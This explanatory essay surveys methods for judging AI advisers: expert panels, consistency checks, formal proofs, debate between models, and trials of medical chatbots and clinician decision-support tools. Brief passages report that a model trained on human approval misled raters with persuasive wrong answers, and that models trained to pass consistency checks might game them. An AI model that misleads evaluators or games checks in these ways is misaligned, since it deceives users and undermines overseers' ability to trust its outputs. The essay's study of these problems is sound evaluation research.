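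Forecasting skill probably carries over to advice to some extent, because almost any advice benefits from finding relevant facts, looking up how often similar things have happened and avoiding overconfidence. But a good forecasting record supports the probabilities in the advice more than the recommendation. Forecasters in a contest are given the questions, whereas a good financial planner may earn her fee by noticing that a client who asks about shares has no emergency savings.

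### Asking experts

Experts can judge advice without waiting for an outcome, but their judgement is more reliable in some fields than in others. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that experts' intuition is valid when their field has regularities to learn and they have had long practice with feedback. A litigator who has seen hundreds of motions succeed or fail meets both conditions. Expert judgement tends to be less reliable in long-range political prediction, where feedback is slow and the same situation seldom recurs.

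If the experts are sometimes wrong, their errors limit what a score against them can mean. For yes-or-no questions, suppose the panel is right with probability r and the adviser with probability a, and that their errors are independent. Then

agreement = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

If the panel is right 85 per cent of the time, a perfect adviser will agree with it 85 per cent of the time. An adviser that agrees 95 per cent of the time must be worse, even though its agreement score is higher. It disagrees with the panel on only 5 questions in 100, so of the 15 that the panel gets wrong, it must get at least 10 wrong too. A developer who trains an adviser to agree with the panel more than 85 per cent of the time is therefore training it to repeat some of the panel's mistakes.

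Experts also react to things other than the content, as when the experts in Shekar and colleagues' study rated AI answers higher without knowing their source. A tester can measure this by giving graders the same advice in two styles, or under two names, and comparing their marks. If changing the style affects the marks as much as changing the content does, the panel can't tell the tester which adviser is better.

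Because expert time is expensive, Goldfarb and colleagues tried in October 2026 to turn experts' standards into an automated grader. They work mainly at Forum AI, which is developing the method, and they applied it to AI systems' answers to questions about the news. Senior experts explained in interviews how they judged particular answers. The researchers wrote these explanations up as rules with examples, which other experts used to label a set of answers. The researchers then adjusted an LLM-based grader to reproduce those labels as closely as they could, and tested it on answers they had held back.

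They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently two experts applied the rules. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They used the F1 score to measure how well the grader matched the answers the experts settled on. F1 combines the share of the grader's labels that are right with the share of the experts' labels it finds, and its maximum is also 1.

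| Judgement | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Grader's match with the experts' final answer (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| What type of source an answer cites | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns use different scales, so 0.97 beside 0.69 does not mean the grader outdid the experts. Goldfarb and colleagues had set a minimum of 0.67 for the experts and 0.70 for the grader. The experts fell just short of their minimum on political lean, where people following the same written rules often disagreed.

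The grader was much less reliable at judging whether an answer as a whole is well sourced, which is what a buyer would care about most. Its overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the experts', where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Two AI coding agents that wrote their own grading rules scored 0.14 and 0.16. Goldfarb and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents did worse because they lacked the experts' reasoning. But the agents also saw no expert labels and had only one round of revision, whereas the researchers repeatedly adjusted their own grader against such labels, so the labels alone might account for much of the difference.

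Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth and that a different panel might have set different targets. They also have not yet validated a grader for factual accuracy. An answer could therefore get the facts wrong and still pass both validated checks by citing respectable sources and treating both parties evenly. They argue that AI companies can't credibly grade their own products. The same reasoning applies to Forum AI's test of its own grader, so another group with its own experts should repeat that test.

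Research is harder to grade by written rules, because a new result may be good in a way nobody anticipated. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues therefore asked the original researchers, who knew the questions best, to judge the results. They gave AI agents, which can carry out long tasks by themselves, research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. The outcome was similar when another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried one of the questions.

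This test is demanding and realistic, and it separates carrying out research from producing a result that a specialist accepts. But two rejections are very little evidence about how often agents fail. By the calculation used earlier for rare errors, they rule out only acceptance rates above about 78 per cent. The original authors may also be unusually hard to please about their own question. A larger test could mix the agents' results with those of human researchers and ask specialists who had worked on neither to judge them.

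### Consistency

A tester who distrusts every available panel can look at the adviser's answers alone. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), Weiss and Shanteau argue that an expert must respond differently to cases that differ and similarly to cases that are alike. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index combines the two:

CWS = variance between ratings of different cases ÷ variance between repeated ratings of the same case

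Suppose an adviser rates the urgency of four patients from 1 to 10 and later, without seeing its earlier ratings, rates them again.

| Patient | First rating | Second rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The overall average is 6. The squared distances of each patient's average from 6 add up to 24.5. Doubling that, because each patient has two ratings, and dividing by 3, one less than the number of patients, gives a variance between patients of 16.33. The squared distances of each rating from that patient's own average add up to 1, and dividing by the four patients gives a variance within patients of 0.25. The index is 16.33 ÷ 0.25, or about 65.

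An adviser that rated everybody 5 would score badly on the index because it never distinguished between patients, and one that answered at random, like Garfinkel's counsellor, would score around 1 over many cases. So a low score is good evidence of incompetence when the cases really differ. In simulated air traffic control, Shanteau and colleagues (2005) found that people's scores fell when they had more aircraft to handle. Scores rose with training, and kept rising after accident counts had stopped improving.

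A high index is much weaker evidence. If we subtract every rating in the table from 11, patient A gets 9 and 8, and patient D gets 2 and 2. The distances between ratings stay the same, so the index is still about 65, but the adviser now sends the most urgent patient home and rushes the least urgent one to hospital. Consistency is necessary for competence in such a task, but not sufficient.

Software can also get a high index too easily. A program that rated urgency by the number of words in the patient's message would give the same message the same rating every time, so the denominator would be zero and the index infinite. Developers can also set an LLM to give almost identical replies to identical questions. A tester should therefore reword each case before repeating it, keeping the medical facts the same. The word-counting program would then rate the same case differently if the new version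 was longer or shorter.

Logic provides further checks, because some answers contradict each other. Suppose an adviser tells a tenant that she has a 70 per cent chance of getting her deposit back, and in another conversation, given the same facts, says she has a 40 per cent chance of not getting it back. The two figures should add up to 100, so a tester who doesn't know the true chance can still tell that at least one is off by 5 percentage points or more.

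Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* to tasks where people could not determine the right answer. A chess program gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. An AI judge denied a defendant bail, then granted it when the researchers added a serious crime to his record. The two decisions were inconsistent, whatever the right decision about bail was.

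Failing a consistency check proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Passing is less informative, though it may still be some evidence of competence. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues found that LLM forecasters' consistency was correlated with their later accuracy. Training a model to pass the checks might well break that link, since a model can learn to make its probabilities add up without learning anything about the world.

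### Checking part of an answer

Mathematics allows a much stronger check. A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. This works even when nobody knows beforehand whether the theorem is true. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

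A Lean proof leaves almost no doubt that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the claim in the manuscript. A careless translation of "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" might omit the requirement that the two numbers be prime, and Lean would accept a trivial proof. Comparing two statements is far quicker than checking a hundred pages of argument, so the method still saves experts a great deal of work.

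The formally proved manuscripts are only weak evidence that the others are correct. The model may have managed formal proofs mainly for the easier results, or for fields where people had already written much of the background in Lean. To estimate how many of the remaining manuscripts are sound, mathematicians could check a random sample of them in full.

Ordinary advice rarely includes proof that it is correct. The parts people can check, such as a sum or a filing deadline, are usually the easy ones, and a legal letter can get them all right while making an argument that any judge would reject.

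AI researchers have therefore looked for ways to help non-experts judge the hard parts. They test each form of help on questions that experts, or people with more information, can already answer. The non-experts judge using only the help, and the researchers then compare their verdicts with the known answers. Wen and colleagues' reading test worked this way, and the help misled the raters more often after the model was trained on approval.

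Help from two opposing models can work better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two LLMs argue for different answers to questions about a text that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the correct answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. They may have done so well because each model had a reason to expose the other's mistakes, although the study differed from Wen and colleagues' in other ways.

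Results like this can justify trust in a method of judging advice if the method works as well on questions experts can't answer as on those they can. That is plausible when the questions are harder only because a document is longer or a contract is more complicated. It is less plausible when the experts' own ideas are flawed, because the tester then has no known answers to use in checking whether the judges are being misled.

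### Moral and strategic advice

A nurse asks an AI adviser whether to report a friend who has been taking medicines from the ward. A tester can check parts of the advice without knowing the right answer. She can look up whether the law obliges the nurse to report, score the adviser's forecasts of what happens to people in the friend's position, and ask experienced nurses whether the advice left out anything important, such as the danger to patients. She can also change the friend's sex or nationality, which shouldn't affect the verdict, or ask for advice about the same events while posing as the friend. If the adviser tells the nurse that loyalty comes first but tells the friend to expect a report and accept that it's deserved, the difference needs explaining.

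None of this establishes how much a friendship should count against a duty. A business owner who asks whether to sell her company poses a similar problem, because the answer depends partly on what the company means to her. A tester could give the adviser separate scores for the law, its forecasts and what it left out, and leave its final recommendation unscored.

Two proposals from 2026 try to go further. The first, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google, 2026), argues that AI systems which gather and shape knowledge on their own need to earn trust through demonstrable competence, falsifiability and intellectually virtuous behaviour. It also calls for technical records of where information came from. For the nurse's question, falsifiability could mean that the adviser has to say which facts would change its recommendation. If it says that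 the friend's having already stopped would make the difference, a tester can add that fact and see whether the recommendation changes. This is useful because the tester can check the advice against the adviser's own reasons, though it doesn't show whether those reasons are good.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* discusses AI tools that help people reason, and what happens as AI systems do more of the work of building them. Forecasting tools should improve without much difficulty, because developers can measure their accuracy. Tools for clarifying concepts are much harder to improve, and Forethought asks what makes a clarification "actually clarifying, rather than just satisfying". People are poor judges of this at the time. If developers reward whatever users find helpful, they may build a tool that is very good at making users feel they have gained insight, whether or not they have.

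Forethought suggests collecting many human judgements about what wise decisions look like, studying how current tools fail, and making tools open enough for outsiders to audit. It also considers using AI systems as judges, which would require showing that errors in the early judges shrink rather than accumulate. It admits that it has no clear picture of the solution. A collection of wise decisions would have the same kind of ceiling as an expert panel, and probably a lower one, since people disagree more about who is wise than about who can treat meningitis.

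The objection about satisfying clarifications can be at least partly tested. Suppose an adviser tells someone with a job offer that her real choice is between security and growth. She may feel that she now understands her decision, but the sentence fits almost anyone with a job offer. To test for this kind of Barnum effect, a tester could swap clarifications between users and see whether they found them just as illuminating.

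A tester could also ask users to judge a set of dilemmas before and after talking to the adviser, and count how often they contradict themselves. Users who have understood a distinction should be able to apply it to new cases, so fewer contradictions would be a good sign. But an adviser could achieve the same result by teaching slogans. Someone who learns always to put her family first will judge every case consistently, even when that rule is a poor guide, such as when her brother is stealing from their mother.

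## Whether a competent adviser improves its users' decisions

Testing people before and after they talk to an adviser is also worthwhile when the right answers are known, because a competent adviser can still leave its users no better off. A tester needs to measure how often the adviser is right alone, how often its users are right without it, and how often they are right with it. Most of the tests described so far measured only the first.

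Users with a good adviser can do much worse than the adviser would alone. They may leave out a decisive fact, misread the answer, or pick the wrong one of several suggestions. They may also accept an error they would have avoided on their own. A tester who types complete questions into a chatbot and marks the replies will not see these failures.

### Ten medical scenarios and 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill in everyday life, such as a student who gets a severe headache at the cinema, and revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action. Participants chose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical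 conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the LLMs.

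| LLM | Named a relevant condition by itself | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the LLMs by themselves named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. For participants who used them, the figures were less than 34.5 per cent and less than 44.2 per cent. These participants were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and significantly worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one in a little under half of its responses.

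The LLMs chose the wrong course of action in more than two cases out of five, so a user who always followed them would have been wrong just as often. They were very good at naming conditions, but their users gained nothing from this. The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the LLMs and their users, because an answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and an LLM that named more would have had more chances to be right.

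Participants who used GPT-4o were nevertheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical questions.

### Where the conversations failed

Participants often left out information the LLM needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant added symptoms later. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains that lasted an hour but did not say where they were or how often they came. The LLM suggested indigestion, but the right answer was gallstones.

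The LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 69 per cent of conversations, but participants named one in their final answers only about half as often. An LLM typically suggested two or three conditions, and 34 per cent of these suggestions were right. Of the conditions participants named, 39 per cent were right, so they did hardly better than picking at random from the LLM's suggestions.

The LLMs themselves caused some of the failures. One gave a participant part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, recommended calling the Australian emergency number. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The second answer was correct because the scenario described bleeding around the brain.

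Bean and colleagues present these two replies as inconsistent, but only the second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of such bleeding. GPT-4o may have been responding to that difference. Its mistake was to reassure the first participant without asking how suddenly the headache began, especially since the other symptoms can also be signs of meningitis. Patients can't be expected to know which details matter most, and Andrew Bean suggested to the reporter that knowing what to ask may be partly the model's responsibility.

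The researchers also replaced the human participants with GPT-4o in 300 conversations, a way of testing LLMs that other researchers had used before. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3 per cent of the time, well above the human participants. Their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to the humans' success. LLMs' scores on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions also predicted users' success poorly. Some LLMs scored over 80 per cent where fewer than 20 per cent of their users succeeded.

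The experiment did not establish why simulated patients did better, but GPT-4o, which played them, probably used its medical knowledge to mention the symptoms that mattered and recognise good suggestions. The researchers told it to act as if it had no such knowledge, yet it could name a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases when asked directly. Its answers were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and adviser, its ten attempts at the course of action were either all right or all wrong, so ten runs of one model are more like one person answering ten times than like ten people.

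### Newer models and real patients

The participants were not ill, and Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher quoted by CNA, points out that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about an invented scenario. It isn't clear that real patients would do better. A person with a real stomach ache can say exactly where it hurts, but she may be frightened, and nobody has written her symptoms down for her.

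The LLMs are also out of date, since the experiment ran from August to October 2024. OpenAI replied that it had phased out the model tested, and that its current models are significantly better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. More questions should help with the missing information. But these are the company's own figures, and they describe what the models do rather than what users then decide.

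Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 models. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) at least involves people with real appointments, who used Google's health app between November 2025 and May 2026. It compares a chatbot with minimal instructions to two LLM agents designed to prepare patients for a visit. Since every group had an LLM, the study can show whether the design of the adviser matters, but not whether patients are better off with an LLM than without one.

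Tests without users can't show whether a competent adviser improves its users' decisions either. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such results depend partly on how the tester asks for the answer. Neither study included anyone who had to describe the emergency and act on the reply.

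### Doctors with an LLM

Doctors know which facts to give an LLM and can judge its suggestions, so less of its competence should be lost when they use it than when laypeople do. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial published in 2024, gave 50 American doctors up to six written cases. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and the others 74. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access to GPT-4 therefore got very little of its advantage, although *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the confidence interval for the difference between the two groups, from −4 to 8 points, is consistent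 with some benefit.

GPT-4 was more useful for deciding how to treat patients. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) studied 92 doctors and found that those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may account for part of the gain.

A trial in Pakistan found a much larger effect. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* involved 60 doctors, all trained to use LLMs, and KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) reports that diagnostic accuracy improved by 27.5 points. KAUST credits the training, but because every doctor had it, the trial can't separate its effect from the LLM's.

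The errors in these trials were the LLM's own, but in *Trust or Verify?* Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) added errors deliberately. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

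*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors did no damage in the three cases without them, the loss in the cases that contained them was about 28 points. The doctors' AI training did not fully protect them from flawed advice.

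But the trial had no group of doctors working without an LLM, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, not how much worse it is than no advice. Some of the doctors who misdiagnosed a case might have done so without any advice. (KAUST mistakenly describes the 14 points as a fall relative to "unassisted physicians".)

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it, or despite having evidence against it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the armed forces. The review attributes the bias to how people allocate their attention. Checking takes effort, and when a machine is usually right, checking usually finds no error.

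To measure the bias, a researcher has to know what the person would have decided alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a method that counts the cases in which wrong advice overturned a person's correct first judgement. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, collected the necessary data from 46 doctors in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer and cited sources from an LLM-based adviser called CORA, and could change their own answer.

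The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They accepted CORA's correction in 64.3 per cent of the cases where they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept their own answers in 64.6 per cent of the cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. So the doctors did not follow CORA blindly, but they gave up about a third of the right answers that it contradicted.

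Citations made the doctors less careful. When doctors thought that none of the cited sources supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept the right one in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they kept the right answer in only 8 of 23. Relying on citations was sensible, because CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of questions where most of the doctors found a supporting source and on 65.8 per cent of the rest. But a source can seem to support a wrong answer, and checking the citations then gives the doctor a reason to believe that answer.

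Cases in which an AI system misleads its users should be counted as a share of the system's errors, not of all cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists' accuracy fell with an AI system's help in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6 per cent. But the system was wrong in only 120 of them, so there were few errors to follow. The study counts 12 observations in which a pathologist was misled into adopting a wrong prediction, a tenth of the system's errors. That is still a better record than the dermatologists', though the 120 may include cases that the pathologists would have got wrong on their own.

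Doctors can do better with the same advice if it comes with a warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the verdicts of three LLMs from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher. The traffic lights would presumably help less with errors that all the LLMs share.

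### How a 90 per cent accurate adviser can lower accuracy

An adviser changes its users' accuracy only where the two disagree. Suppose that nobody abandons an answer that the adviser shares, and that nobody finds the right answer when both are wrong. Then

accuracy with help = B + s × A + k × U

B is the share of cases in which the user and the adviser would each be right on their own, A is the share in which only the adviser would be right, and U is the share in which only the user would be right. Users accept a share s of the adviser's corrections and keep a share k of their right answers when the adviser contradicts them.

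In the invented example below, users are right 85 per cent of the time, the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Users accept only 40 per cent of the adviser's corrections, and when it contradicts a right answer, they keep that answer only 20 per cent of the time. The last two columns are calculated from Chanda and colleagues' figures.

| Who was right at first | Invented example: cases | Users right after advice | Dermatology study: decisions | Doctors right after advice |
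|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 765 | 765 | 473 | 467 |
| Only the adviser | 135 | 54 | 171 | 110 |
| Only the user | 85 | 17 | 48 | 31 |
| Neither | 15 | 0 | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 836 | 736 | 608 |

The users in the example end up right 83.6 per cent of the time. They would have been right more often without the adviser, and more often still if they had always followed its advice.

If users followed the adviser equally often whether it was right or wrong, it would help them, because it is right in 135 of the disagreements and they are right in 85. It would harm them only if they followed its errors more than about 1.6 times as readily as its corrections. That would be unusual, and the dermatologists did the opposite, following 35 per cent of CORA's errors and 64 per cent of its corrections. The harmful pattern could arise if an adviser's wrong answers are unusually persuasive, as some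 became in Wen and colleagues' experiments, or if its errors fall mostly where users feel unsure.

An adviser can much more easily make decisions worse when its users are more accurate than it is. Specialists who are right 95 per cent of the time will drop to 92.5 per cent if they follow a 90 per cent accurate adviser in half of their disagreements, even when its errors are no more persuasive than its corrections. The same adviser could therefore improve decisions at a village clinic and worsen them at a teaching hospital.

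CORA alone would have been right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, so the doctors improved with its help but did worse than it would have done without them. They rejected 61 of its corrections and kept only 31 right answers when it was wrong. They could have beaten CORA by accepting more of its corrections without also accepting more of its errors. However, Medical Economics reports a JAMA essay which argues that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it usually also beats humans and AI together. Hospitals that rely on a doctor to catch an AI system's errors assume that the doctor can recognise them, but AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people are not always effective and consistent reviewers.

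### Penda Health

Written cases leave out patients, who may ignore good advice or recover despite bad advice. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested an LLM tool called AI Consult with real patients. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and an internship. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

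*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI support tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Every clinician who answered a survey about the tool said it had improved their care. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

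Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, so an independent check was desirable. The reviewing doctors judged errors from the records alone, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller records, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the AI group, but the difference could still have been due to chance, with a plausible range from 13 fewer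 failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

As in the earlier study, the clinicians with AI Consult kept better records, and reviewers were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied. The tool therefore improved clinicians' records, and perhaps their care, but had no detectable effect on whether patients got better.

This does not show that AI Consult is useless. About 98 per cent of the patients did well without it, which left little to improve, and two weeks is too short to see the benefit of catching high blood pressure, for example. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

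### What trials and tests can each establish

A randomised trial decides by chance who gets the adviser, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck. When people choose for themselves, a comparison can easily mislead, because those who ask a chatbot about a headache may be sicker than those who don't, and would then do worse even if its advice were excellent. A trial also measures everything from the user's first message to the final decision, and compares the result with how people do using the help they already have. A test of the adviser alone can't show whether people tell it the right things, follow its advice, or would have done as well with a search engine.

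A trial often can't show whether the adviser was right. When patients do no better, the advice may have been bad, the clinicians may have ignored it, or the illness may have passed by itself. When they do better, it may be only because the adviser prompted clinicians to think again. A pop-up that told clinicians to look again at every tenth patient might prevent some errors without containing any medical knowledge, just as half an hour with ELIZA may have helped some people think. To rule this out, a trial could give one group plain reminders in place of the LLM's advice.

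Trials are also poor at finding rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues recorded 33 hospital admissions and deaths, none of which reviewers attributed to AI Consult, but they warn that their data provide little evidence about rare harms. A tester can test the adviser on a thousand emergencies without endangering anyone, and can repeat the test when the model changes. The Kenyan trial's results appeared almost a year after it ended, and GPT-4o was an old model by then.

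The two methods work best together. In the same trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and judged 92 per cent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in only 19.5 per cent of these cases and partly in another 57.3 per cent, and the experts thought most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. A more accurate LLM would probably have made little difference to these patients unless the clinicians had also acted on more of its advice.
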